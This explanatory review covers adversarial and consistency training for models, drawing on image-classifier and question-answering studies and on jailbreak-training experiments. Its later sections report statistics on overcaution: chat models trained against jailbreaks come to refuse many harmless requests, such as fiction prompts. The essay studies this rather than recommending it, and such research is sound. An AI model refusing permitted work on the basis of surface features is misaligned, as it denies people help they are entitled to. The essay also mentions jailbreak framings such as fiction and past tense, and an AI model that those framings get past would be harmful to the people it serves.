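Consistency training makes the assumption explicit by teaching a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain version. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as teaching a model to ignore irrelevant cues. One of its examples is a model that won't help build a bomb but will write realistic fiction about building one. If the fiction contains working instructions, they are as dangerous as they would be without the story, so the fictional framing is irrelevant.

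*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives a less clear example. The plain prompt asks for a phishing scam script, and the altered prompt asks for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a victim and tries to extract bank details. A model trained by ordinary fine-tuning wrote the scene, while one trained by the paper's new method refused, and Han and colleagues present the refusal as the success. An attacker could have sent the altered prompt to get a usable script, but a screenwriter could also have sent it, since films contain many such scenes. Whether the two prompts have the same correct response depends on how much the dialogue would help a real scammer, but the training procedure is built on the assumption that they do.

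A poisoner could copy the toxicologist's question about colchicine word for word, and a model that sees only the text would have to treat the two senders alike. Searching harder for rewordings that the model handles badly cannot help it tell the senders apart, so the developer has to choose one response that is acceptable for everyone who might plausibly send the message.

The argument also applies to harmless requests if the developer includes them in the training data. The adversary could start from "Is antifreeze poisonous to dogs?" and search for rewordings that make the model refuse, such as "How much antifreeze does it take to kill a dog?" If emergency advice is the correct response to both, low worst-case loss would imply a good answer for a frightened owner who asks the second question. So the choice of requests and target responses matters at least as much as the strength of the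 attack.

### How attacks can increase reliance on spurious features

Adversarial training can make a model less robust to natural distribution shifts even if every altered input keeps its correct answer. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed this in a model simple enough to solve exactly, which predicts a number *Y* from several features. Core features determine *Y*, apart from some noise, and spurious features only correlate with the core features. In a picture of a bird, the bird would be a core feature and the water behind it a spurious one.

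The predictor multiplies each feature in the list *X* by its weight in the list θ and adds the results, giving the prediction ⟨*X*, θ⟩. An attacker may change the features by δ, within a budget ε. The budget commonly limits one of three quantities: the sum of the absolute changes to all features (an ℓ1 attack), the Euclidean length of the change (an ℓ2 attack), or the largest change to any one feature (an ℓ∞ attack).

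Let *r* be the predictor's error before the attack. The attack moves the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩, and by Hölder's inequality the size of this movement is at most ε‖θ‖<sub>q</sub>, where 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1 for an ℓ<sub>p</sub> attack. The attacker can always reach that limit and can choose the direction that makes the error larger. The inner maximisation therefore has an exact solution:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|r|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

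To get the adversarial loss, one averages this over the data. The features and the noise follow normal distributions, so *r* does too, with mean zero and variance *s*². The average of *r*² is then *s*², the ordinary squared error, and the average of |*r*| is *c*₁*s*, where *c*₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Expanding the square and averaging each part gives *s*² + 2*c*₁*s*ε‖θ‖<sub>q</sub> + ε²‖θ‖<sub>q</sub>², which rearranges to Theorem 1 of Moayeri and colleagues:

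$$L=c_2s^2+\big(c_1s+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$$

Adversarial training thus accepts some ordinary error in exchange for smaller weights, and the type of attack determines how to measure their size.

Against an ℓ1 attack, the relevant size is the largest single weight, because the attacker does best by changing only the feature with that weight. Spreading weight over more features, including spurious ones, can therefore reduce the predictor's exposure. It also helps against an ℓ2 attack, since splitting a weight of 1 evenly between two features reduces the length of the weight vector from 1 to about 0.71.

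An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so its effect on the prediction depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Moving weight from one feature to another leaves this sum unchanged. But a spurious feature that varies on a larger scale than the core features needs less weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so relying on it reduces the sum.

An example with two features shows the size of the effect. Each feature has a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and *Y* equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attack budget is 0.5. One predictor uses only the core feature, with weights (1, 0), and the other uses both features, with weights (0.8, 0.2).

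For the weights (1, 0), noise is the only source of ordinary error, so *s*² = 0.01. Under an ℓ2 attack, the adversarial loss is 0.363 × 0.01 + (0.798 × 0.1 + 0.5)², or about 0.340. For (0.8, 0.2), the ordinary squared error rises to 0.026, but the length of the weights falls to 0.825. The adversarial loss is 0.363 × 0.026 + (0.798 × 0.161 + 0.5 × 0.825)², or about 0.302. The same calculation for the other attacks gives the following losses.

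| Attack | All weight on the core feature | Some weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.340 | 0.289 |
| ℓ2 | 0.340 | 0.302 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.340 | 0.405 |
| ℓ∞, with the spurious feature on three times the scale | 0.340 | 0.325 |

In the last row, the weight on the spurious feature is a third of 0.2, so the feature contributes as much to the prediction as before. Smaller weights alone do not explain the gain under the ℓ2 attack. The best predictor that uses only the core feature has a weight of about 0.93 and an adversarial loss of 0.322, which is still worse than 0.302.

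Now suppose that a natural shift, such as a new data source, makes the two features independent. With no attacker present, the predictor with weights (1, 0) still has a squared error of 0.01. The predictor with weights (0.8, 0.2), which does better under attack, has a squared error of 0.01 + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.09, nine times as high.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, larger budgets led to more reliance on the spurious features. With very strong ℓ1 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights levelled off at their share of all features, as if the predictor no longer distinguished between the two kinds. However, the theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which fits a photograph's background better than its overall colour.

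### Tests on twenty image classifiers

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks released by Salman and colleagues. The networks were ResNets of two sizes, each trained against either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks at one of five strengths. Moayeri and colleagues compared them with ordinarily trained networks on five test datasets.

ImageNet-9 contains objects pasted onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other, from a random picture. The drop in accuracy from the first to the second indicates how much a network relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger drop than the ordinary networks, as did five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random,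 while the ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ2 training lost 18.9%.

Waterbirds combines land birds and water birds with backgrounds of land and water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. After the researchers trained a new final layer for this task, all ten of the ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background didn't match.

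Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the important part of a picture or the rest of it, using RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, and compared the effects on accuracy. Stronger ℓ2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to the important part in both datasets. Stronger ℓ∞ training did so only in RIVAL10, which has ten categories, while Salient ImageNet-1M has a thousand. They suggest that backgrounds are less distinctive when there are so many categories, so small changes are enough to disrupt them. This explanation would fit the theory's condition about scale, but they did not test it directly.

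The last dataset was ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The ratio of a network's ObjectNet accuracy to its ImageNet accuracy was lower after adversarial training. The same ratio hardly changed for ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect the object and background together and leave their correlation intact. This contrast is good evidence that broken correlations are part of the problem. However, the ratio corrects for ordinary accuracy more crudely than the fitted line used by Taori and colleagues, because less accurate networks may have a lower ratio even with ordinary training. The strongest ℓ2 training had cut one ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%, which could explain some of the fall in its ratio.

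In an experiment in the opposite direction, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that the tint partly predicted the label, then trained networks in the ordinary way. The more reliable the tint, the better the networks resisted attacks, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. The tint helped up to four times as much under attack as on unattacked pictures. A network can therefore do well on a robustness test by using a shortcut that also works in the test data.

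Later studies narrowed this conclusion. Wang and colleagues' analysis found that ℓ∞ attacks can reduce reliance on a spurious feature, but they found no comparable benefit from ℓ2 attacks. The few gains in their ℓ2 experiments were scattered in a way that suggested noise. Their main calculations also used a very small attack budget of 0.01, so any gains may not extend to the stronger attacks that developers use. According to *Corner Cases* (2025), later research by Moayeri and colleagues found that a network's reliance on spurious features depended more on its training data than on its training method.

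*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data with 70 features designed to be easy to attack. Adversarial training caused a small network to drop exactly those 70, even in settings where an ordinary network had room to represent every feature. Adversarial training seems to select features by how hard they are for an attacker to disrupt, which is different from whether they determine the right answer.

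### When the correct response is always refusal

The theory and tests above concern pictures, which keep their correct labels when an attacker alters them. An altered picture of a goldfinch should still be labelled a goldfinch, so knowing that a picture was altered doesn't help a network choose the label. A network that gave every altered picture the same label would be wrong nearly every time.

Jailbreak data often lack this protection. *R2D2*, an adversarial training method introduced in *HarmBench* (2024), keeps a changing pool of attack prompts and trains the model to answer all of them with one fixed refusal. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this kind of training with much less computation, by altering the numbers that represent each word instead of searching for new text. It also used a single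 target, "Sorry, I can't do that", for every harmful prompt. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) chose at random from 20 refusals, which varies the wording but still trains the model to refuse every time.

The objective in these methods shows where the pressure to refuse comes from. Xhonneux and colleagues write the full version with three terms:

$$\min_\theta\ -\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

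The first term makes the refusal *y* more likely when the model receives an attacked prompt, and the second makes the harmful answer *ŷ* less likely. A model that refuses everything does best on both terms. The third term rewards good answers in *D<sub>u</sub>*, a set of ordinary conversations, and R2D2 needed it to stop the model from refusing every prompt. In a second version of their method, Xhonneux and colleagues left out the ordinary conversations and instead penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

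Training on ordinary conversations, however, penalises a model for refusing everything, but not for refusing everything that resembles a harmful training prompt, because ordinary conversations don't look like attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 often refused harmless requests with the same grammatical form as its harmful training prompts. Earlier tests had missed this because they used chat formatting when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness.

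An invented example shows how large the problem can become. A developer trains a model to refuse 1,000 harmful prompts, all with a fictional frame, meaning that each asks for something inside a story or role-play. In use, the model receives 10,000 prompts with fictional frames, of which 100 are harmful.

| Rule the model could learn | Correct in training | Harmful prompts refused in use | Harmless prompts refused in use |
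|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every fictional frame | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 |
| Refuse if the underlying request is harmful | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the data don't favour the better one. A test containing only jailbreaks would not distinguish them either, because both would have an attack success rate of zero. The fictional frame is a shortcut that works in both training and the test, like the tint in the CIFAR-10 pictures. If the model learns the simpler rule, it wrongly refuses 9,900 people, and 99% of its refusals of fictional prompts are mistakes.

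Now the developer adds 1,000 harmless prompts with fictional frames, each paired with a proper answer. Refusing every prompt with a fictional frame is then correct for only 1,000 of the 2,000, the same as answering every one. The frame no longer predicts the target, so the model has to learn to use another feature that does. Judging the underlying request still gives the correct response to all 2,000 prompts.

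There is some evidence that models do take the easier route of reacting to a prompt's surface features instead of judging its intent. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates a prompt's intent from its spurious features, such as formatting and alarming words, and tracks a model through reinforcement learning on safety data. In the first 40 steps, the model's refusals came to depend heavily on the formatting around the prompt. That dependence then weakened, but refusals of harmless requests kept rising until about step 100, which suggests a shift towards reacting to particular words. By then the reward was close to its maximum, so the model had little left to gain by learning to judge intent. Liu and colleagues inferred this explanation from the training curves and did not observe it directly. Even bland phrases may become associated with refusal if they appear in harmful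 training prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives "Can you help me" as an example.

Harmless examples therefore have to rule out more than one shortcut. If the 1,000 added prompts were all gentle fairy tales, a model could get every training prompt right by refusing any story that mentioned a weapon or a scam, and it would still refuse crime novelists. Liu and colleagues address this by finding the words in a harmful prompt that most affect the model's refusal, then having another model write a harmless request that uses the same words.

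The proportion of harmful prompts also matters. In the balanced training set, half of all fictional prompts are harmful, compared with one in 100 in use. Suppose a phrase is ten times as common in harmful fictional prompts as in harmless ones. A prompt containing it is then harmful about 91% of the time in training but about 9% of the time in use. A model that carried over the training proportions would tend to refuse these prompts in use, and most of those refusals would be wrong. The developer could add more harmless prompts to the training set, although a single harmful answer may do enough damage to justify a fair number of mistaken refusals.

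Gupta and colleagues tried a one-to-one mixture of this kind, and it removed some but not all of the extra refusals. For the harmless prompts, they trained the model on replies it had already written, filtered only to remove refusals. This can teach a model to answer more often, but it gives the model no examples better than the answers it already writes.

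## What happened when language models were trained on questions written to fool them?

Before chat models were common, language researchers tested whether inputs written to fool a model make good training data. They used adversarial data collection, in which people write questions while watching a model answer them, and usually earn a bonus for each question the model gets wrong. The researchers then trained new models on these questions. In the best experiments, they also trained models on the same number of questions from people who weren't trying to fool a model, to measure the effect of writing questions adversarially.

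### A randomised comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, gave workers the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and asked for five questions with answers in the passage. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool a second model, ELECTRA, and the third saw no model. All three groups used the same passages and earned the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay.

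Without random assignment, the most inventive workers might have chosen the adversarial job, and their questions might have been better training data whether or not they were trying to fool a model. The researchers also matched the datasets by taking, for each passage, as many ordinary questions as there were questions that had fooled BERT. This gave about 11,300 training questions of each kind. They trained BERT, ELECTRA and a third model, RoBERTa, ten times on each dataset.

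Training on the fooling questions improved RoBERTa's scores on other adversarial tests. An earlier team had collected three sets of questions written to fool RoBERTa, BERT and an older model called BiDAF. Kaushik and colleagues report that RoBERTa scored 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points higher on these sets after training on fooling questions than after training on ordinary ones, although the second gain is nearer ten in their table of results. The scores are the percentage of questions on which the model gave exactly the marked answer.

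They then tested the models on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources. RoBERTa's exact-match scores were as follows.

| Test dataset | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of questions written to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| DuoRC | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| HotpotQA | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
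| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| RACE | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| Relation Extraction | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TextbookQA | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Average | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

RoBERTa scored lower on 11 of the 12 datasets after training on the fooling questions than after training on ordinary ones. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also collected it adversarially. Natural Questions is the most relevant dataset because it consists of queries that people typed into Google to find something out. RoBERTa scored 6.3 points lower on it after training on the fooling questions. ELECTRA also did worse on 11 datasets, and BERT did worse on all 12.

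RoBERTa's average shortfall on the 12 datasets was smaller, at about 2.3 points, when workers wrote questions to fool ELECTRA instead of BERT.

### Why keeping only the successful questions did harm

In adversarial data collection, people write differently because they are trying to fool a model, and researchers usually keep only the questions that succeed. To separate these two factors, Kaushik and colleagues drew the questions for the table's middle column at random from everything the adversarial group had written, whether or not it fooled the model. They took the same number of questions per passage as before.

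Training on the fooling questions lowered RoBERTa's average by 5.9 points compared with training on ordinary questions, while training on the random sample lowered it by 1.3. The random sample also kept nearly all of the benefit on the three adversarial tests, and did slightly better than the fooling questions on two of them. So most of the benefit came from asking people to write adversarially, and most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. The random sample also included many of those questions, so selection may do more harm than this comparison shows.

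Mixing the fooling questions with ordinary data didn't remove the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the 12 datasets after training on 23,100 questions from an existing dataset. Adding the 11,300 fooling questions reduced this to 42.2, while adding the random sample raised it to 47.0 and adding ordinary questions raised it to 47.7. AdvProp had shown that mixing ordinary and adversarial pictures could improve an image classifier, but in this experiment the effect depended on which adversarial examples were added.

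One likely cause is that selection narrows the range of questions. BERT seems to have been good at finding names and dates, so workers had less reason to ask about them, and the questions they did ask about them were less likely to be selected. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 368 of the ordinary questions began with "who" or "when", compared with 285 in the random adversarial sample and 209 of those that fooled BERT. Some workers also wrote contrived questions, such as one asking for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in the passage.

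Selecting questions that fool a model can also select for wrong labels. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly appears to have been fooled. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions, although they discarded all work by anyone who made too many errors. They did not measure how many wrong labels remained among the questions that appeared to fool a model.

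Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, did look for such errors when they tried selection by failure on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI chat model. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They first trained the model on 10,000 ordinary examples, then replaced up to 500 for each of the three labels with others that the trained model had got wrong.

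The replacements didn't help. Accuracy on difficult tests from other sources was 59.4%, compared with 59.5% when the researchers chose the replacements at random. On easier outside tests it was 78.6%, compared with 79.2%. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the selected examples, 54% seemed to have the wrong label, compared with 4% in the original data. Some of these labels probably reflected reasonable disagreement, since people often interpret such sentences differently.

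Choosing examples the model was uncertain about worked better. Accuracy on the difficult tests rose to 61.1%, and only 24% of the inspected examples seemed mislabelled. A third of the selected examples were the same under both methods, so Stacey and colleagues suggest that choosing by uncertainty keeps many of the useful hard examples while leaving out more of the errors. They selected from existing examples, so their experiment does not test the effect of asking people to write new ones.

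Test sets can have the same problem. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models to filter easy examples out of four datasets. The filtering kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed. For ImageNet-A, people checked the pictures after selection, which reduced this risk.

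Red-teaming often selects examples in a similar way, since it usually keeps the jailbreaks that worked. The equivalent of a wrong label would be a harmless request that a tester marked as harmful. The model would "fail" by answering it properly, and the developer would then train the model to refuse.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that adversarial data needed more than one round to show its value. They also used natural language inference, but the only two possible answers were that a statement followed from a passage or that it didn't. To make many rounds practical, they used just ten passages, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday.

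The researchers collected statements about these passages in three ways. Some workers saw no model, some tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout, and others tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each method ran for 20 rounds of 550 statements, and about 7,000 statements per method remained after checking.

Eight researchers wrote a test of 1,000 statements about the same passages, then removed 21 that crowd workers often labelled differently. They meant the statements to be hard, but they wrote them without a model to fool and didn't select them because a model had failed on them. This makes the test fairer than ImageNet-A or the hard subset of OR-Bench for comparing training methods.

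Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but the gains from it soon slowed. By round 20, the model trained on data written to fool a repeatedly updated model had 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. Training on data written to fool an unchanging model gave accuracy between these two. People scored 93.2%.

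The data also helped a different model, ALBERT, though by less. Its accuracy was 83.1% when trained on ordinary data, 84.6% on data written to fool the unchanging model, and 85.8% on data written to fool the updated model, which is about 16% fewer errors than with ordinary data. Adversarial examples cost roughly twice as much as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues considered them better value in the long run because buying more ordinary examples had stopped helping much.

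### Why the two experiments had different results

Retraining the model after each round made workers find new tricks. A worker can use the same trick indefinitely against an unchanging model, but the trick stops earning bonuses once researchers retrain the model on examples of it. Statements written against the updated model became more complex over the rounds, and the complete set had 25,600 distinct pairs of neighbouring words, compared with 23,300 in the ordinary set.

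The data from the updated method also offered fewer shortcuts. A model that saw only the statements, without the passages, guessed 69.7% of the labels in that data correctly, compared with 75.4% in the ordinary data.

More rounds also meant more data about each passage. By round 20, Wallace and colleagues had roughly 700 training examples per passage, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had about three. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the best difficulty for training examples rises with the amount of data. The proposed reason is that hard examples require larger changes to a model, and those changes don't generalise well when there are too few examples. This could explain why ordinary data did better at first. But the amount of data alone can't explain the advantage of updating the model, because workers wrote just as many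 statements for the model that wasn't updated.

The two teams also treated unsuccessful attempts differently. Wallace and colleagues trained on every statement that passed their checks, whether or not it had fooled the model, so their data was more like Kaushik and colleagues' random sample than the set of questions that had fooled the model. At least three other workers checked each statement, and its writer received the bonus only if they confirmed the label. This should have removed many of the statements that seemed to fool the model only because they were mislabelled, which tend to accumulate when examples are selected for the model's errors.

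The studies differed most in their tests. Kaushik and colleagues used new passages and new styles of question, while Wallace and colleagues wrote new statements about the ten passages used in training. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside tests, HANS and MNLI, adversarial data no longer had an advantage. All three training methods had similar accuracy, and none clearly improved on the starting model.

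The two results are therefore compatible. Many rounds of adversarial writing covered a small subject more thoroughly than ordinary writing did, but there is no evidence that this helped on other subjects. Image classifiers had shown a similar difference between neighbouring video frames and new photographs. A chat model might get better at handling many variations on a request for a weapon without getting better at replying to someone who hasn't slept in four days.

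*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that adversarially trained models can still fail when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it, because the small, fixed sets of harmful prompts used in training cover too little of the variety of language. It proposes generating a much wider range of training prompts.

Recent studies of difficulty in general also give little reason to prefer the hardest examples. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the examples in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them. Training on only easy or only hard examples didn't produce consistent gains across the full range of difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tested a model that processes both pictures and text. Training it on hard ImageNet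 pictures improved its accuracy on ImageNet by 7.1% but reduced it by 14.1% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions. Training on pictures of medium difficulty balanced the two better.

At least one recent result clearly favours adversarial data. *PeerReveal* (2026) describes a detector for peer reviews written by AI. Extra training on adversarial reviews raised its score from 71.0 to 81.2, while the same number of ordinary AI reviews raised it only to 72.4. A model wrote both kinds, so the experiment avoided the differences between workers that can complicate studies that use human writers. However, detecting machine-written text is a very different task from answering people's questions.

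### Offensive messages and false alarms

The closest early equivalent of training against jailbreaks is an experiment on offensive messages. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 of these messages in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. Workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. The researchers added nine harmless small-talk messages to each set for every offensive one.

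About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained swear words, compared with under 3% in each adversarial round. Workers trying to beat the classifier relied more on figurative language, negation and general knowledge.

The table shows F1 scores for offensive messages. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

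| Test | Original classifier | After ordinary data | After adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Offensive messages written without a classifier | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Offensive messages written to beat the classifier | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero on the last test because the researchers had kept only messages that it missed. Adversarial data helped a great deal against further attacks, but ordinary data gave better results on the other two tests.

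The Wikipedia comments are the closest thing here to natural inputs, since their writers weren't trying to fool this classifier. The precision and recall figures imply that, for every 1,000 offensive comments, the original classifier caught about 815 and wrongly flagged about 140 harmless ones. After training on ordinary data, it caught 820 and wrongly flagged about 180. After training on three rounds of adversarial data, it caught 861 (46 more than the original) but wrongly flagged about 345 (about 205 more).

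A likely reason is that all the adversarial messages were offensive, while the harmless ones were easy small talk. The classifier could therefore learn to flag anything suspicious, much as a chat model can learn to refuse every request framed as fiction. Dinan and colleagues also reset the classifier's flagging threshold after training, using messages like those in the new data, which may explain some of the extra false alarms.

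The classifier became harder to fool, but the improvement was limited to the kind of attack workers had practised. In the third round, workers fooled it on an average of 1.6 out of five attempts, down from 4.6 in the first. When the researchers then let them reply within a conversation, the average rose to 2.9. After one person mentioned enjoying reading, for example, a worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count", which is insulting only in context.

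Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, found a similar rise in false alarms and then reduced it. They retrained a hate speech classifier over several rounds and tested it on HateCheck, a set of short hateful and harmless messages. In the first round, 65% of the new training messages were hateful. After training on them, the classifier correctly identified 91% of HateCheck's hateful messages, but its accuracy on the harmless ones fell to 67%.

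From the second round onwards, half of the new data consisted of messages edited slightly to change their correct label. For example, an annotator might replace the minority group in a hateful message with "the local council", which made the message harmless. The researchers also asked for harmless messages that a classifier might mistake for hate. After two rounds of this, the classifier identified 95% of the hateful messages and 93% of the harmless ones.

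Vidgen and colleagues did not train a classifier on the same amount of ordinary data, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from adversarial writing. They had also told annotators about common weaknesses of hate speech classifiers, and HateCheck tests for many of the same ones. The fall and recovery in performance on harmless messages are still informative, because they happened within one project and followed a change in the kind of data the annotators wrote.

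## Does training against jailbreaks make chat models refuse harmless requests?

Early classifiers for offensive messages flagged more harmless messages after adversarial training. Similarly, small chat models refused harmless requests much more often after researchers trained them on jailbreaks alone. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced this increase, though how much varied widely between experiments. A few studies report almost no extra refusals, but several of them tested models on requests that hardly any model would refuse.

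### Five training sets from one pool of jailbreaks

The experiment by Gupta and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of jailbreak data. They used the 2,388 WildJailbreak prompts to which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had given both harmful and safe replies. Most of these rarely worked as jailbreaks. Only 115 produced a harmful reply in at least 80% of attempts, while 741 did so in fewer than 5%.

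For each prompt, the researchers picked one of the model's own safe replies at random and used it as the target wherever that prompt appeared. They then built five training sets:

- Hard contained the jailbreaks in order of difficulty, starting with the hardest.
- Random contained the same jailbreaks in random order.
- Control contained the same number of plainly worded harmless prompts, each with a reply from the model.
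- Hard-Mixed alternated the Hard jailbreaks with jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, one for one.
- Random-Mixed did the same with the Random jailbreaks.

The researchers tested each model halfway through its training set. By then the Hard model had seen the 1,194 hardest jailbreaks, and the Random model had seen 1,194 from the whole range. The researchers expected little benefit from training on the easier half, which had drawn harmful replies in less than about one in ten attempts. They chose this cut-off after looking at how difficulty was distributed, and they list the timing of that choice as a weakness.

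The control is necessary because any further training can change how often a model refuses, even if the data is unrelated to safety. The control model was trained on the same number of examples as the Hard model, using the same method and targets from the same source. If refusals rise much more in the Hard model than in the control, the jailbreaks and their targets are the likely cause. The mixed models were trained on twice as many examples, so Gupta and colleagues compared them with a control trained for twice as long.

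None of the five sets consisted of plainly worded harmful requests, so the comparison can't show whether the extra refusals came from the jailbreaks' disguises or just from training on harmful requests.

### Fewer harmful answers and many more refusals

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. WildGuardMix is a separate collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts refused, WildJailbreak | Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts refused, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless prompts refused, WildGuardMix |
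|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Longer control | 13.6% | 30.5% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest jailbreaks cut successful attacks by about four fifths. It also made the model refuse most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks and nearly a third of harmless prompts that didn't. The increase in refusals of plain prompts is more worrying for ordinary users, who seldom write prompts that look like jailbreaks.

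Extra training in general explains little of this. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, refusals rose by 61 points in the Hard model and 10 in the control. On plain prompts, they rose by 27.5 points in the Hard model and 0.2 in the control. Even the control's small rise may come from refusals in its training targets, which the researchers did not filter out.

Mixing harmless prompts into the training cut refusals substantially, but the models still refused more often than the original on all three tests of harmless prompts. The Hard-Mixed model refused plain harmless prompts about three times as often as the original. Random-Mixed refused WildJailbreak's harmless prompts no more often than the longer control did, but it refused the WildGuardMix prompts far more often than that control. Its harmless training examples came from WildJailbreak, so they seem to have helped most on prompts from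 the same source.

On ClearHarm, a test of plainly harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 1.1% in the original model to 0.1% in the Hard and Hard-Mixed models. It rose to 6.8% in the control, which suggests that further training on harmless prompts alone can weaken a model's existing safety behaviour.

The benefit of the mixed sets was less consistent on jailbreaks from WildGuardMix. Hard-Mixed training reduced the attack success rate only from 3.2% to 2.9%, and Random-Mixed training raised it to 4.4%. Gupta and colleagues write that results on all three safety tests remained well below the original model's, but the WildGuardMix figures in their table contradict this.

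Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are jailbreaks, the rest are plain and harmless, and both kinds resemble the test prompts. The original model would give about 12 harmful answers and refuse about 450 harmless requests, while the Hard-Mixed model would give about five harmful answers and refuse about 1,420 harmless requests. That is roughly 150 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. A developer might accept that many refusals to prevent one answer that helps with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent an insulting joke.

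### A smaller model and easier jailbreaks

The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 changed even more. Hard training cut its attack success rate from 20.1% to 1.1%, but raised its refusal rate from 14.3% to 90.0% on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts and from 5.1% to 55.1% on plain harmless prompts. With the mixed set, the attack success rate was 3.4%, and the model refused 66.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts and 19.0% of the plain ones.

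Gupta and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less capacity to tell a real jailbreak from a harmless imitation. This is reasonable but only a guess, since the evidence comes from two models in one family. The attack success rate of the smaller model's control also fell, from 20.1% to 11.8%, without any jailbreaks in its training, so some of the Hard model's safety improvement may have come from further training of any kind.

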